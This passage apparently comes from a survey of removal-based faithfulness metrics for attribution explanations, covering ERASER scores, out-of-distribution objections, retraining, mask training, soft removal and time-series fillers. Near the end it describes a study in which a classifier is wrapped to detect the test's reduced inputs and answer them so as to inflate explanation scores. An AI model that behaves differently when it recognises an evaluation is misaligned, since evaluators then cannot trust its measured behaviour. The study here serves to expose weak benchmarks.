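In a model that only adds up its inputs, the two scores carry the same information. They sum to 1.25 here whatever the order, so a higher comprehensiveness always comes with a lower sufficiency. When elements interact, one score may not determine the other. In the earlier example of a review containing both "awful" and "dreadful", either of which is enough for a negative prediction, an explanation that highlights only "awful" scores very well on sufficiency and very poorly on comprehensiveness.

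### Decision flips and correlations

Chan and colleagues compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with four other removal scores. Two of these check whether the predicted label changes and ignore smaller movements in the probability. Let $c(x)$ be the predicted label. The first, which Chan and colleagues credit to Chrysostomou and Aletras, removes only the top-ranked element:

$$\text{DFMIT} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c(x \setminus r_{1:1}) \neq c(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

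The name stands for "decision flip, most informative token". The other, "decision flip, fraction of tokens", is the smallest share of elements whose removal, in order of importance, changes the label:

$$\text{DFFOT} = \min\left\{\tfrac{k}{d} : c(x \setminus r_{1:k}) \neq c(x)\right\}$$

The score is 1 if the label never changes, and lower is better. Chan and colleagues trace it to Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which tested attention weights, the numbers in a network that set how much each element contributes to a combined representation. That paper also compared zeroing the largest weight with zeroing a random one, and in many cases neither changed the decision. A test of a single element therefore often cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

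The remaining two scores use the attribution values as well as their order. Let $u$ be the list of attributions from highest to lowest, $x_{(k)}$ the element ranked $k$, and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise together in a straight line. The importance correlation removes each element by itself and puts it back before removing the next:

$$\text{CORR} = -\rho\big(u,\ [S(x \setminus x_{(1)}), \dots, S(x \setminus x_{(d)})]\big)$$

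The minus sign is there because removing a more important element should leave a lower probability. Monotonicity starts from an empty input and adds the elements back, least important first. It correlates each element's attribution with the probability just after that element returns:

$$\text{MONO} = \rho\big(u,\ [S(x),\ S(x \setminus r_{1:1}), \dots, S(x \setminus r_{1:d-1})]\big)$$

The table shows all six scores for the four-input model. The decision flips require a label, so suppose the model predicts "positive" when its output is at least 0.5. The last column gives the average number of model runs per text for each score in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, which used film reviews and news articles. Those experiments computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency at the five percentages.

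| Score | Better | Value for the correct attributions | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFMIT | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DFFOT | Lower | 0.50 | 39.4 |
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.75 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 0.50 | 5 |
| Importance correlation | Higher | 1.00 | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.99 | 87.1 |

A perfect explanation fails DFMIT here, because removing $x_4$ leaves an output of 0.6 and the answer stays "positive". Its monotonicity score is just below 1 because the output rises in unequal steps, not in a straight line, as the inputs are restored. It gets the maximum score only on the importance correlation, which needs one model run per element, or about 193 runs for an average text in the longer of the two film-review datasets.

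Chan and colleagues point out that a decision flip is less likely if the model gives an empty input the same label as the original input. If a model labels an empty input "negative", an explanation of a "negative" prediction could look worse than an equally good explanation of a "positive" one.

### Reading the numbers

The ERASER results show why a removal score needs a reference point. DeYoung and colleagues scored three methods of ranking words, and random rankings, on a film-review classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM. They also measured how closely each ranking matched the evidence people had marked, using the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is closer).

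| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.187 on a scale that runs up to 1, about three times the random value. LIME is best on both removal scores, although it agrees with people much less than the attention weights do. This fits the earlier argument that plausibility and correctness are different properties.

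On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a worse sufficiency score than random rankings (0.583 versus 0.487, where lower is better). Without the random baseline, a reader could not have known that 0.583 was a poor score.

Some of the scores are negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model was more confident without the supposedly important words, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency is harder to interpret. LIME's sufficiency on a dataset of yes/no questions was −0.154, so the model was more confident when it saw only the top-ranked words than when it saw the whole passage. The rule that lower is better makes this a better score than zero, even though zero would mean the selected words reproduced the original probability exactly, which seems closer to what sufficiency is supposed to measure.

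Some papers define sufficiency so that higher is better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, defines it as the share of cases in which the model makes the same prediction when given only the top-ranked elements. Palikhe and colleagues keep the original ERASER direction, in which lower is better. A sufficiency of 0.9 is excellent under the first definition and terrible under ERASER's. Because the name is the same, readers have to check the formula, or the arrow in the table heading, before comparing results.

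### Deleting, masking or replacing

"Removing" a word can mean deleting it, which shifts the later words, or replacing it with another token. Edin and colleagues replace words with the mask token used to train BERT and similar models. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use its end-of-text token instead. Differences between BERT's and GPT-2's scores may therefore come from the replacement token as well as the model.

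Some attribution methods, such as LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, also need a filler. Edin and colleagues use the same filler in these methods as in the test. This makes sense, because a method that correctly measures the effect of deleting a word could otherwise score poorly for failing to predict the effect of masking it. But sharing the filler favours these methods over those that never use it. With any filler, removing many words can produce an out-of-distribution input, and part of the drop may then come from the unusual input rather than the missing words.

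Percentages are difficult to use on the short inputs in ERASER, whose datasets have average input lengths ranging from 16 to 4,761 tokens. In a 16-token input, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so two of the five cut-offs remove either nothing or the same single token, depending on the rounding.

### Single events or segments

In long sequences, single elements may be too small a unit. One event in a loan application often means little without the events around it, and Shapley values for many events take a lot of computation. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) cuts each trace into segments and computes one SHAP value per segment. Cutting a trace of 30 events into eight segments reduces the number of subsets from about a billion to 256.

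To find the cuts, they first count how often each activity directly follows each other activity in the log. This gives a probability $T[a,b]$ that activity $b$ comes next after $a$. The cost of a segment is the sum of $-\log T$ over its internal transitions, so common transitions are cheap and rare ones expensive. (A transition that never occurs in the log gets a fixed penalty.) An algorithm then chooses the cuts that minimise

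$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{cost} + \beta \times \text{number of cuts}.$$

Suppose a trace contains "submit application", "check documents", "validate application" and "create offer". The first two transitions are common and the last is less common, so the algorithm may start a new segment at "create offer". Each cut removes one transition from the total, so under this formula the method in effect cuts wherever a transition is rarer than a threshold set by $\beta$.

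To compute the SHAP values, Sahatova and colleagues replace the events in whole segments with a typical event, which has the most common value of each categorical feature and the mean of each numerical one. They then test the explanations by overwriting the most important segments with average values from 100 training cases. Because segments differ in length, they choose enough to cover 40% of the trace, which takes 12 single events or about five segments. They record the change in the prediction relative to its original value, then repeat the test with the unimportant segments. The change should be large for the important segments and small for the unimportant ones.

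One study compared three kinds of unit on a loan-application log, explaining an LSTM's predictions. The LSTM predicts from the first 30 events whether an application will be cancelled or accepted. One kind of unit, "distribution-based" segments, comes from an earlier method that was not designed for business processes.

| Unit | Predicted cancelled: important / unimportant | Predicted accepted: important / unimportant |
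|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.832 / 0.005 | 0.909 / 0.525 |
| Distribution-based segments | 0.773 / 0.005 | 1.352 / 0.329 |
| Segments cut at rare transitions | 0.769 / 0.008 | 1.278 / 0.233 |

Sahatova and colleagues conclude that segments are somewhat less faithful than single events but easier to understand. Their results support the loss of faithfulness for applications the model predicted would be cancelled, but for those it predicted would be accepted, segments did better than single events on both measures. The researchers suggest that overwriting scattered events disrupts the links between neighbours, even when the events themselves are unimportant. The evidence for this is weak because the model's output for these cases is close to zero, which makes small absolute changes large in relative terms, and because the standard deviations for the important parts are around 0.8.

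The benefit also depends on the log. One log of administrative cases from a Dutch municipality had 283 different activities. Most transitions in it were rare, and the algorithm produced about 13 segments of roughly two events each. Such short segments add little context to single events.

The same question arises for time series, where simple ways of dividing the series seem to work. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tried eight ways of dividing a series before computing SHAP values. The number of segments mattered more than how they divided the series, and segments of equal length usually performed at least as well as more elaborate alternatives.

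They also found a problem with using segment scores in a removal test. The test ranks individual time points, and simply giving each point its segment's full score can rank points in long segments too high. Suppose a 50-point segment has a score of 0.5 and a 5-point segment has a score of 0.2. The test would remove the long segment first, although its points contribute only 0.01 each on average, compared with 0.04 in the short one. Dividing each segment's score by its length corrects this. In the experiments, this correction improved the removal scores in most cases where segments differed in length and made almost no difference where the lengths were equal.

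### Filling gaps in a time series

A time series has no mask symbol, and deleting points would change its length and timing, so the experimenter has to replace them with other numbers. Those numbers can themselves look like evidence for one of the classes.

One safeguard is to compare two removal orders that use the same filler. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use the degradation score:

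$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[S_{\text{least first},\,i} - S_{\text{most first},\,i}\big]$$

Each term compares the probability after removing the $i$ least important points with the probability after removing the $i$ most important. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the ranking made no difference. In the four-input example, the score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If a filler lowers the prediction by the same amount at every position, the effect cancels out.

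The cancellation is often incomplete. Baer and colleagues scored occlusion on the same classifier and the same benchmark, called Wafer, with six fillers:

| Filler | Replacement for each removed point | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|
| Local mean | Average of the point and those just before it | 0.329 |
| Inversion | The series' maximum minus the point's value | 0.139 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.138 |
| Uniform noise | Random value within the series' range | 0.034 |
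| Sign flip | The value with its sign reversed | 0.021 |
| Gaussian noise | Random value with the series' mean and spread | −0.164 |

The attributions were the same throughout, but their scores range from fairly good to worse than useless. A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), uses the same score with only zeros and Gaussian noise as fillers. In the Wafer results, those two fillers produce scores with opposite signs.

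Averages can also hide differences between classes. On another two-class benchmark, with zero as the filler, occlusion had an average degradation score of 0.205. Baer and colleagues then subtracted a penalty of half the difference between the two classes' averages, which reduced the score to −0.001. Since they sampled 300 cases from each class, one class must have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. They suspect that the classifier associates the filler with one of the classes. Replacing points with zeros in a series of that class would then support the prediction, even if the attribution had found the right points.

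Another approach replaces the removed points with values from a contrasting example. Papadeas and colleagues describe a test that takes the average series of each class and picks the one for which the model gives the original prediction the lowest probability. The test copies values from that series into the explained series, most important points first. It then runs in reverse, restoring the original values to the contrasting series. The score is the area under the probability curve from the second run minus the area from the first, and the best possible value is close to 1.

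The contrasting-example test can disagree with tests that use noise or means. On a dataset of arm movements, Papadeas and colleagues found that SHAP values scored better on the contrasting-example test when computed with a background of average values, but better on a test based on noise and means when computed with a background of zeros. The researchers attribute such inconsistencies partly to the classifiers, which had not seen noise-filled series in training.

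### Generated text

A removal score for a classifier can track the probability of a single label. When the model generates a passage instead, the experimenter has to decide what counts as preserving that passage after removing parts of the input.

One solution is to keep the original answer fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it after each removal. Walker and Ewetz do this by overwriting sentences of the prompt with end-of-text tokens, starting with the most important. On two question-answering datasets, their graph-based attributions scored better than attributions based on direct links between output and prompt in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also measures only the probability of the original wording, so it may miss that the model could still give the same answer in different words.

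Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, let the model write a new answer and check whether the original content is still there. Let $y$ be a sentence from the original answer, $x_S$ the prompt sentences that an explanation selects as its source, and $F$ a measure of how well a new text retains $y$. They define

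$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y).$$

These scores measure what remains rather than what is lost, so their directions are the reverse of those in ERASER. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. The "faithfulness gap" is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness.

They use three versions of $F$:

- **Entailment.** A separate language model judges whether the new text implies $y$ or contradicts it. The judge's third option, neutral, is left out.
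- **Cosine similarity.** Another model turns sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the similarity between $y$ and the closest sentence in the new text.
- **Likelihood.** The score is the log-probability of the original sentence under the shortened prompt, on a scale where the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0. This version does not need a new text.

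In the main test, language models received lists of separate facts about a person and had to write a biography based only on those facts. The table shows the faithfulness gap for biographies by Llama 3.1 8B. ESCI, the paper's own method, is a small network trained to pick out the influential prompt sentences. String matching selects the facts whose wording resembles the sentence being explained.

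| Explanation | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to score the sentences | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Llama, asked about its own output | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

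Random selection scores lowest on all three measures, though only narrowly on cosine similarity and likelihood, so each measure seems to detect some difference between the explanation methods and chance. The measures rank the other methods differently. String matching is first on likelihood but well behind ESCI on entailment. Rezaee and colleagues regard entailment as the gold standard and attribute string matching's high scores to copied wording. However, they also call string matching a "quasi-ground truth" for this task, and a model that has to write a biography from listed facts probably takes each statement from the fact it resembles. If so, string matching's low entailment score may reflect a weakness in the entailment measure.

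The lack of a neutral option may partly explain that weakness. If the new biography omits the person's birthplace, it neither implies nor contradicts the original sentence stating it, but the judge must still favor entailment or contradiction. ESCI's comprehensiveness on entailment was 0.512, which is high for a text written without the supposedly essential facts. Rezaee and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model can fill in plausible details from memory.

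They also report that ESCI outperforms the models' explanations of their own output. On entailment, this is true for Llama but not for Gemma 2 9B, the other model compared. Gemma's own explanations had a gap of 0.289, against 0.228 for ESCI.

The gap also depends on how much of the prompt an explanation selects. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score, so different methods can select different amounts. On the likelihood measure, an explanation that selected the entire prompt would have a gap of almost exactly 1, because keeping everything scores 1 and removing everything scores 0. It would score higher than every method in the table without identifying the source of the output. ERASER prevents this by using fixed percentages, so every ranking is tested on the same number of elements.

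## When removal produces inputs the model never saw

Removal scores rest on the assumption that a model's response to a damaged sequence reveals how it handled the intact one. The standard objection to this assumption has four steps:

1. A removal score credits an explanation when the output falls after the top-ranked elements disappear.
2. Deleting or overwriting those elements often produces an out-of-distribution input, such as a review with half its words masked.
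3. A model's output can fall on such an input merely because the input is strange.
4. A fall in the output is therefore not enough to show that the missing elements carried evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect in step 3 can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, and a standard classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the first classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

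Their second demonstration is less convincing, because the test measured the model correctly. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly anyway, which they took as proof that the test had rewarded a completely wrong ranking. But all 16 inputs share a noise term, and a least-squares model will generally use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel the noise in the other four. The fall in accuracy therefore reflected the model's dependence on those 12 inputs, even though the ranking did not match which inputs carried information about the label.

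Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a similar point in general terms. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the fall, and that a version of the model trained on masked inputs would be a different model.

They still object to out-of-distribution inputs, but on the grounds that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the training data. If the model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative and the mask 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45.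 If training had started from a different random seed and left the mask at 0.90, the importance would be 0.05. This objection is stronger because it holds even though the model's response to the mask is real. It also means the replies should be judged by whether training determined how the model responds to missing elements.

### Retraining on reduced inputs

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). They overwrite the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in both the training and test images, then train a new network from scratch. Overwriting pixels according to a good ranking should lower the new network's accuracy faster than overwriting them at random. By this standard, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random.

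*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts the idea to text by masking words and retraining repeatedly, again with random masking as the baseline. The computation required limits both versions. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The text version needs an explanation of every training example, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP, and retraining large language models is also difficult.

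A bigger problem is that the retrained network is not the one the explanations describe. A model might rely on "awful" and ignore "dreadful" in a dataset where the two words usually appear together. A correct explanation highlights "awful". But if that word is removed from every review, the new model will learn to use "dreadful", so accuracy barely falls and the correct explanation gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant input is removed. That helps to detect redundancy in the data, but it does not show which of the redundant inputs the original model used. ROAR also gives one score for a whole set of explanations, so it cannot evaluate an individual one.

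### Training with random masks

Hase and colleagues instead train the model to make predictions from fragments. For each training text, they add a second copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

They also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models: using the mask token, deleting the words, setting their embeddings to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging predictions over replacements suggested by a language model. They removed the same random words with each method and measured the loss of accuracy, reasoning that any difference must come from how unlike the training data the resulting inputs were. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy least. Zeroed embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and averaging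 over suggested replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. The last result is ambiguous, because a fluent replacement can introduce evidence for the wrong label without being unlike the training data. When the models were trained with masks, the differences almost vanished, and accuracy on texts with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points.

The training also changed the removal scores. The table gives results, in percentage points, for a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The Anchors method looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Random search tries many random selections and keeps the one that scores best.

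| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, mask-trained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Lower sufficiency is better, so Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary model but loses to it on the mask-trained one. Random search found fragments that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, but it could not do this for the mask-trained model. Hase and colleagues infer that the scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, because more fragments push the model's confidence to an extreme.

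That is probably part of the explanation. Training on fragments may also reward a model for using backup evidence, so that it actually depends less on any few words. Comprehensiveness would then fall because the model had changed, not because the earlier scores were artefacts. Either way, the method suits developers who can train the model this way before releasing it.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) offers some evidence that adapting a model to masks makes removal scores more reliable. Its experiments add increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method, so the correct order of the resulting explainers is known. Removal scores from a model fine-tuned on masked inputs recovered this order better than existing metrics did, on images, time series and text. This is a fair test for noise, but a method can also be systematically wrong, which random noise does not imitate.

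### Comparing with equally damaged inputs

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that fine-tuning answers a hypothetical question about a model that understands masks, when an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. They leave the model alone and change the comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the original score survives:

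$$\text{retention} = \frac{S(r) - S(\emptyset)}{S(x) - S(\emptyset)}$$

Here $S(\emptyset)$ is the score for an empty input. They repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size and report the win rate, the share of random selections that the explanation beats. The random selections are just as fragmentary, so any general damage from fragmenting the input should lower both scores equally.

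One version of the test deleted the unwanted tokens, and the other replaced them with tokens drawn from other texts in the dataset. For Llama 3.2 on a sentence-pair task, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same explanations looked either very good or worse than chance. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate, 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. Across seven models and four datasets, switching between the two versions moved attention across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. Most gaps were far smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts.

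Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness itself depends on the removal method. Their results may show only that deletion and replacement test different claims. This narrower reading fits the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which ties faithfulness to a stated set of interventions. Their replacement texts are not natural language either. One turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an". Agreement between the two tests is reassuring, but when they disagree, there is no reason to trust one over the other.

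The random baseline is still valuable. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of baseline and counts a ranking as faithful only if masking its top words hurts performance more than masking random words does.

### Natural replacements for generative models

Masks are a particular problem for autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it and, unlike BERT, have usually never seen a mask token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the important words with other words that make sense in context. Their procedure uses a second language model as an editor:

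1. Fine-tune the editor to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label.
2. Ask the model under study to label a text, and use an attribution method to rank the words.
3. Blank out the top 10% and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the model's second-choice label.
4. If the model's answer does not change, blank out another 10%, and stop at 50%.

The score is the average percentage of words blanked out. Lower is better because a good attribution method should direct the editor to the words that matter, so a few changes are enough.

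To check that the edited texts were familiar to the model, they measured how improbable the model found them. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of a sample of originals. The model was Gemma-2b, in a general instruction-following version and a version fine-tuned for the task. These are the percentages of out-of-distribution texts for film-review sentences, with the words ranked by gradient size:

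| Replacement | Instruction-following model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 0.3 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 0.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 0.0 |

The editors clearly produce more natural text for the instruction-following model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh read the right-hand column as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate any kind of damage. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect unusual text, so the near-zero figures may show that the detector stopped working.

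On the fine-tuned model, the smaller editor had to change 33.5% of the words when they were ranked by gradient size, compared with 44.6% when they were ranked at random. Integrated gradients did no better than random, at 45.7%. The differences were smaller on the instruction-following model, and for news articles no method consistently beat random selection. The methods ranked in nearly the same order with all three editors, but other kinds of replacement gave conflicting orders on the instruction-following model.

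Unlike masks, natural replacements can add evidence as well as remove it. When the editor changes "dull" to "thrilling", the prediction flips partly because negative evidence is gone and partly because positive evidence has been added. The editor can also insert "thrilling" in place of a word that played no part in the original prediction, so the test partly measures where a text is easy to edit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh themselves warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that any generated replacement requires a second model whose validity also needs checking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that synthetic text may contain hidden patterns that language models respond to, and that unnatural text may trigger a refusal, which would register as a large but irrelevant change in output.

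### Soft removal

Another reply is to damage every element a little instead of removing some completely. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero, according to the word's attribution score. For a word with embedding $x_i$ and a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1,

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i),$$

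where $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones as long as the embedding, each entry is 1 with probability $q_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The sufficiency test uses $q_i = a_i$, so a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers. The comprehensiveness test uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$, and the same word keeps about 20%.

Let $D(z) = \max(0,\, S(x) - S(z))$ be the fall in the prediction's probability when $z$ replaces the original input, and let $x^0$ be an input of all zeros. Their normalised scores then simplify to

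$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(x'_{\text{keep}})}{D(x^0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(x'_{\text{drop}})}{D(x^0)}.$$

Higher is better for both soft scores, unlike ordinary sufficiency. If the original probability is 0.9, the all-zero input gives 0.5 and the softly retained input gives 0.8, then Soft-NS is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. The soft scores use the size of each attribution as well as the ranking. In tests by Zhao and Aletras, real explanations scored better than random ones more often with the soft scores than with the ordinary versions. But an embedding with a third of its numbers set to zero does not correspond to any word either, so the inputs may only be less strange, or strange in a different way.

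#### A bias towards high scores

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the version used for generative models. That version makes one random draw per word and either keeps the whole embedding or sets it to zero. (The softness then lies only in averaging over many draws, since each draw removes whole words.) It measures the change in the probabilities $p_j$ of all possible next tokens with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

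$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_j \big(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

With $H_0$ as the distance for an all-zero input, Soft-NS is $\max(0, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})/H_0$ and Soft-NC is $H_{\text{drop}}/H_0$.

If each word is kept with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. Giving every word a high score therefore keeps more of the text and improves a method's result on sufficiency, whether or not the method has found the right words.

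The repair is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second 1.07. With $\pi = 0.5$, the first method's scores don't change, and the second's are raised to the power of one half, which makes them identical to the first's. Huang and Chan call the resulting metrics π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. They compute them for targets $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

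The correction changes the ranking of the methods, as in these sufficiency results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a word's representation inside the network, and Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Expected words kept before correction | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
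| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores rank second before the correction and last after it, while attention and value zeroing move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The evidence against the original Soft-NC is weaker, because random scores remove the most words in that test but their Soft-NC was 0.005, about the same as for the gradient methods.

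The next table shows the corrected scores averaged over five datasets, three for classification and two for open-ended generation. DeepLIFT attributes a prediction to parts of the input by comparing the network's activity on that input with its activity on a reference input.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, π-Soft-NS | Llama-3.1-8B, π-Soft-NC | Mistral-7B, π-Soft-NS | Mistral-7B, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
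| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

On sufficiency, every method beats random scores on both models, and none stands out. Grad-ELLM's first place on comprehensiveness, which Huang and Chan emphasise, is fragile. On Llama, it comes from a single dataset of yes/no questions, where the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, value zeroing and attention average about 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many network layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each dataset and model, while most competing methods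 ran with default settings. On Mistral, random scores match integrated gradients and beat gradient times input, so π-Soft-NC hardly separates explanations from noise there.

Huang and Chan also report that methods beat random scores only when the target share is above about one half. They cannot say whether this is because models need context to do the task or because the methods order the top words badly. The repair makes the comparison between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still be unlike any that natural text produces.

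### Inflating the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far a removal score can depend on behaviour that never matters in ordinary use. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They put a wrapper around a classifier to detect whether an input is a complete text or one of the test's reduced texts. The wrapper passes complete texts to the classifier and gives reduced texts whatever answer suits the test.

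The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews. The classifier's predictions on complete reviews were the same with and without the wrapper.

| Explanation | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words score far better with the wrapper than any real method does without it. Hsia and colleagues say the wrapper also leaves the explanations of complete reviews unchanged. This is clearest for attention, which needs only the complete review. The wrapper could in principle affect LIME's explanations, because LIME builds them by running the model on reduced texts.

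The result shows that a high removal score is not enough to certify an explanation, at least when the person reporting it also controls the model. It also supports step 2 of the objection, because the component that recognised reduced reviews was right 85% to 94% of the time. If a network can tell the test inputs from real ones, an ordinary model may well treat them differently too.

This result does not show that removal scores are useless for comparing methods on a single model without a wrapper, and nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces such a wrapper. The scores are also accurate in one sense, since removing the highlighted words does make the wrapped model's confidence collapse. But the collapse has nothing to do with how the model handles complete reviews, which is what the explanation is about. Comparing these removals with random ones on the same wrapped model might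 reveal the manipulation, but Hsia and colleagues trained a separate wrapper for each explanation method, so their figures do not show whether it would.

Even when the evaluator is trained on masked inputs, an explanation can score well without reflecting the classifier's reasons. Hsia and colleagues showed this with EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts to predict the label from the highlighted words. They took the classifier's prediction and, without using the classifier again, highlighted the words most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten words, and with a hundred it practically matched the classifier's own 92.5%, because the words were good evidence for the label. Hsia and colleagues conclude that neither set of metrics is suitable as a benchmark, though they leave open that someone may find a better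 one.

### Limiting removals to possible sequences

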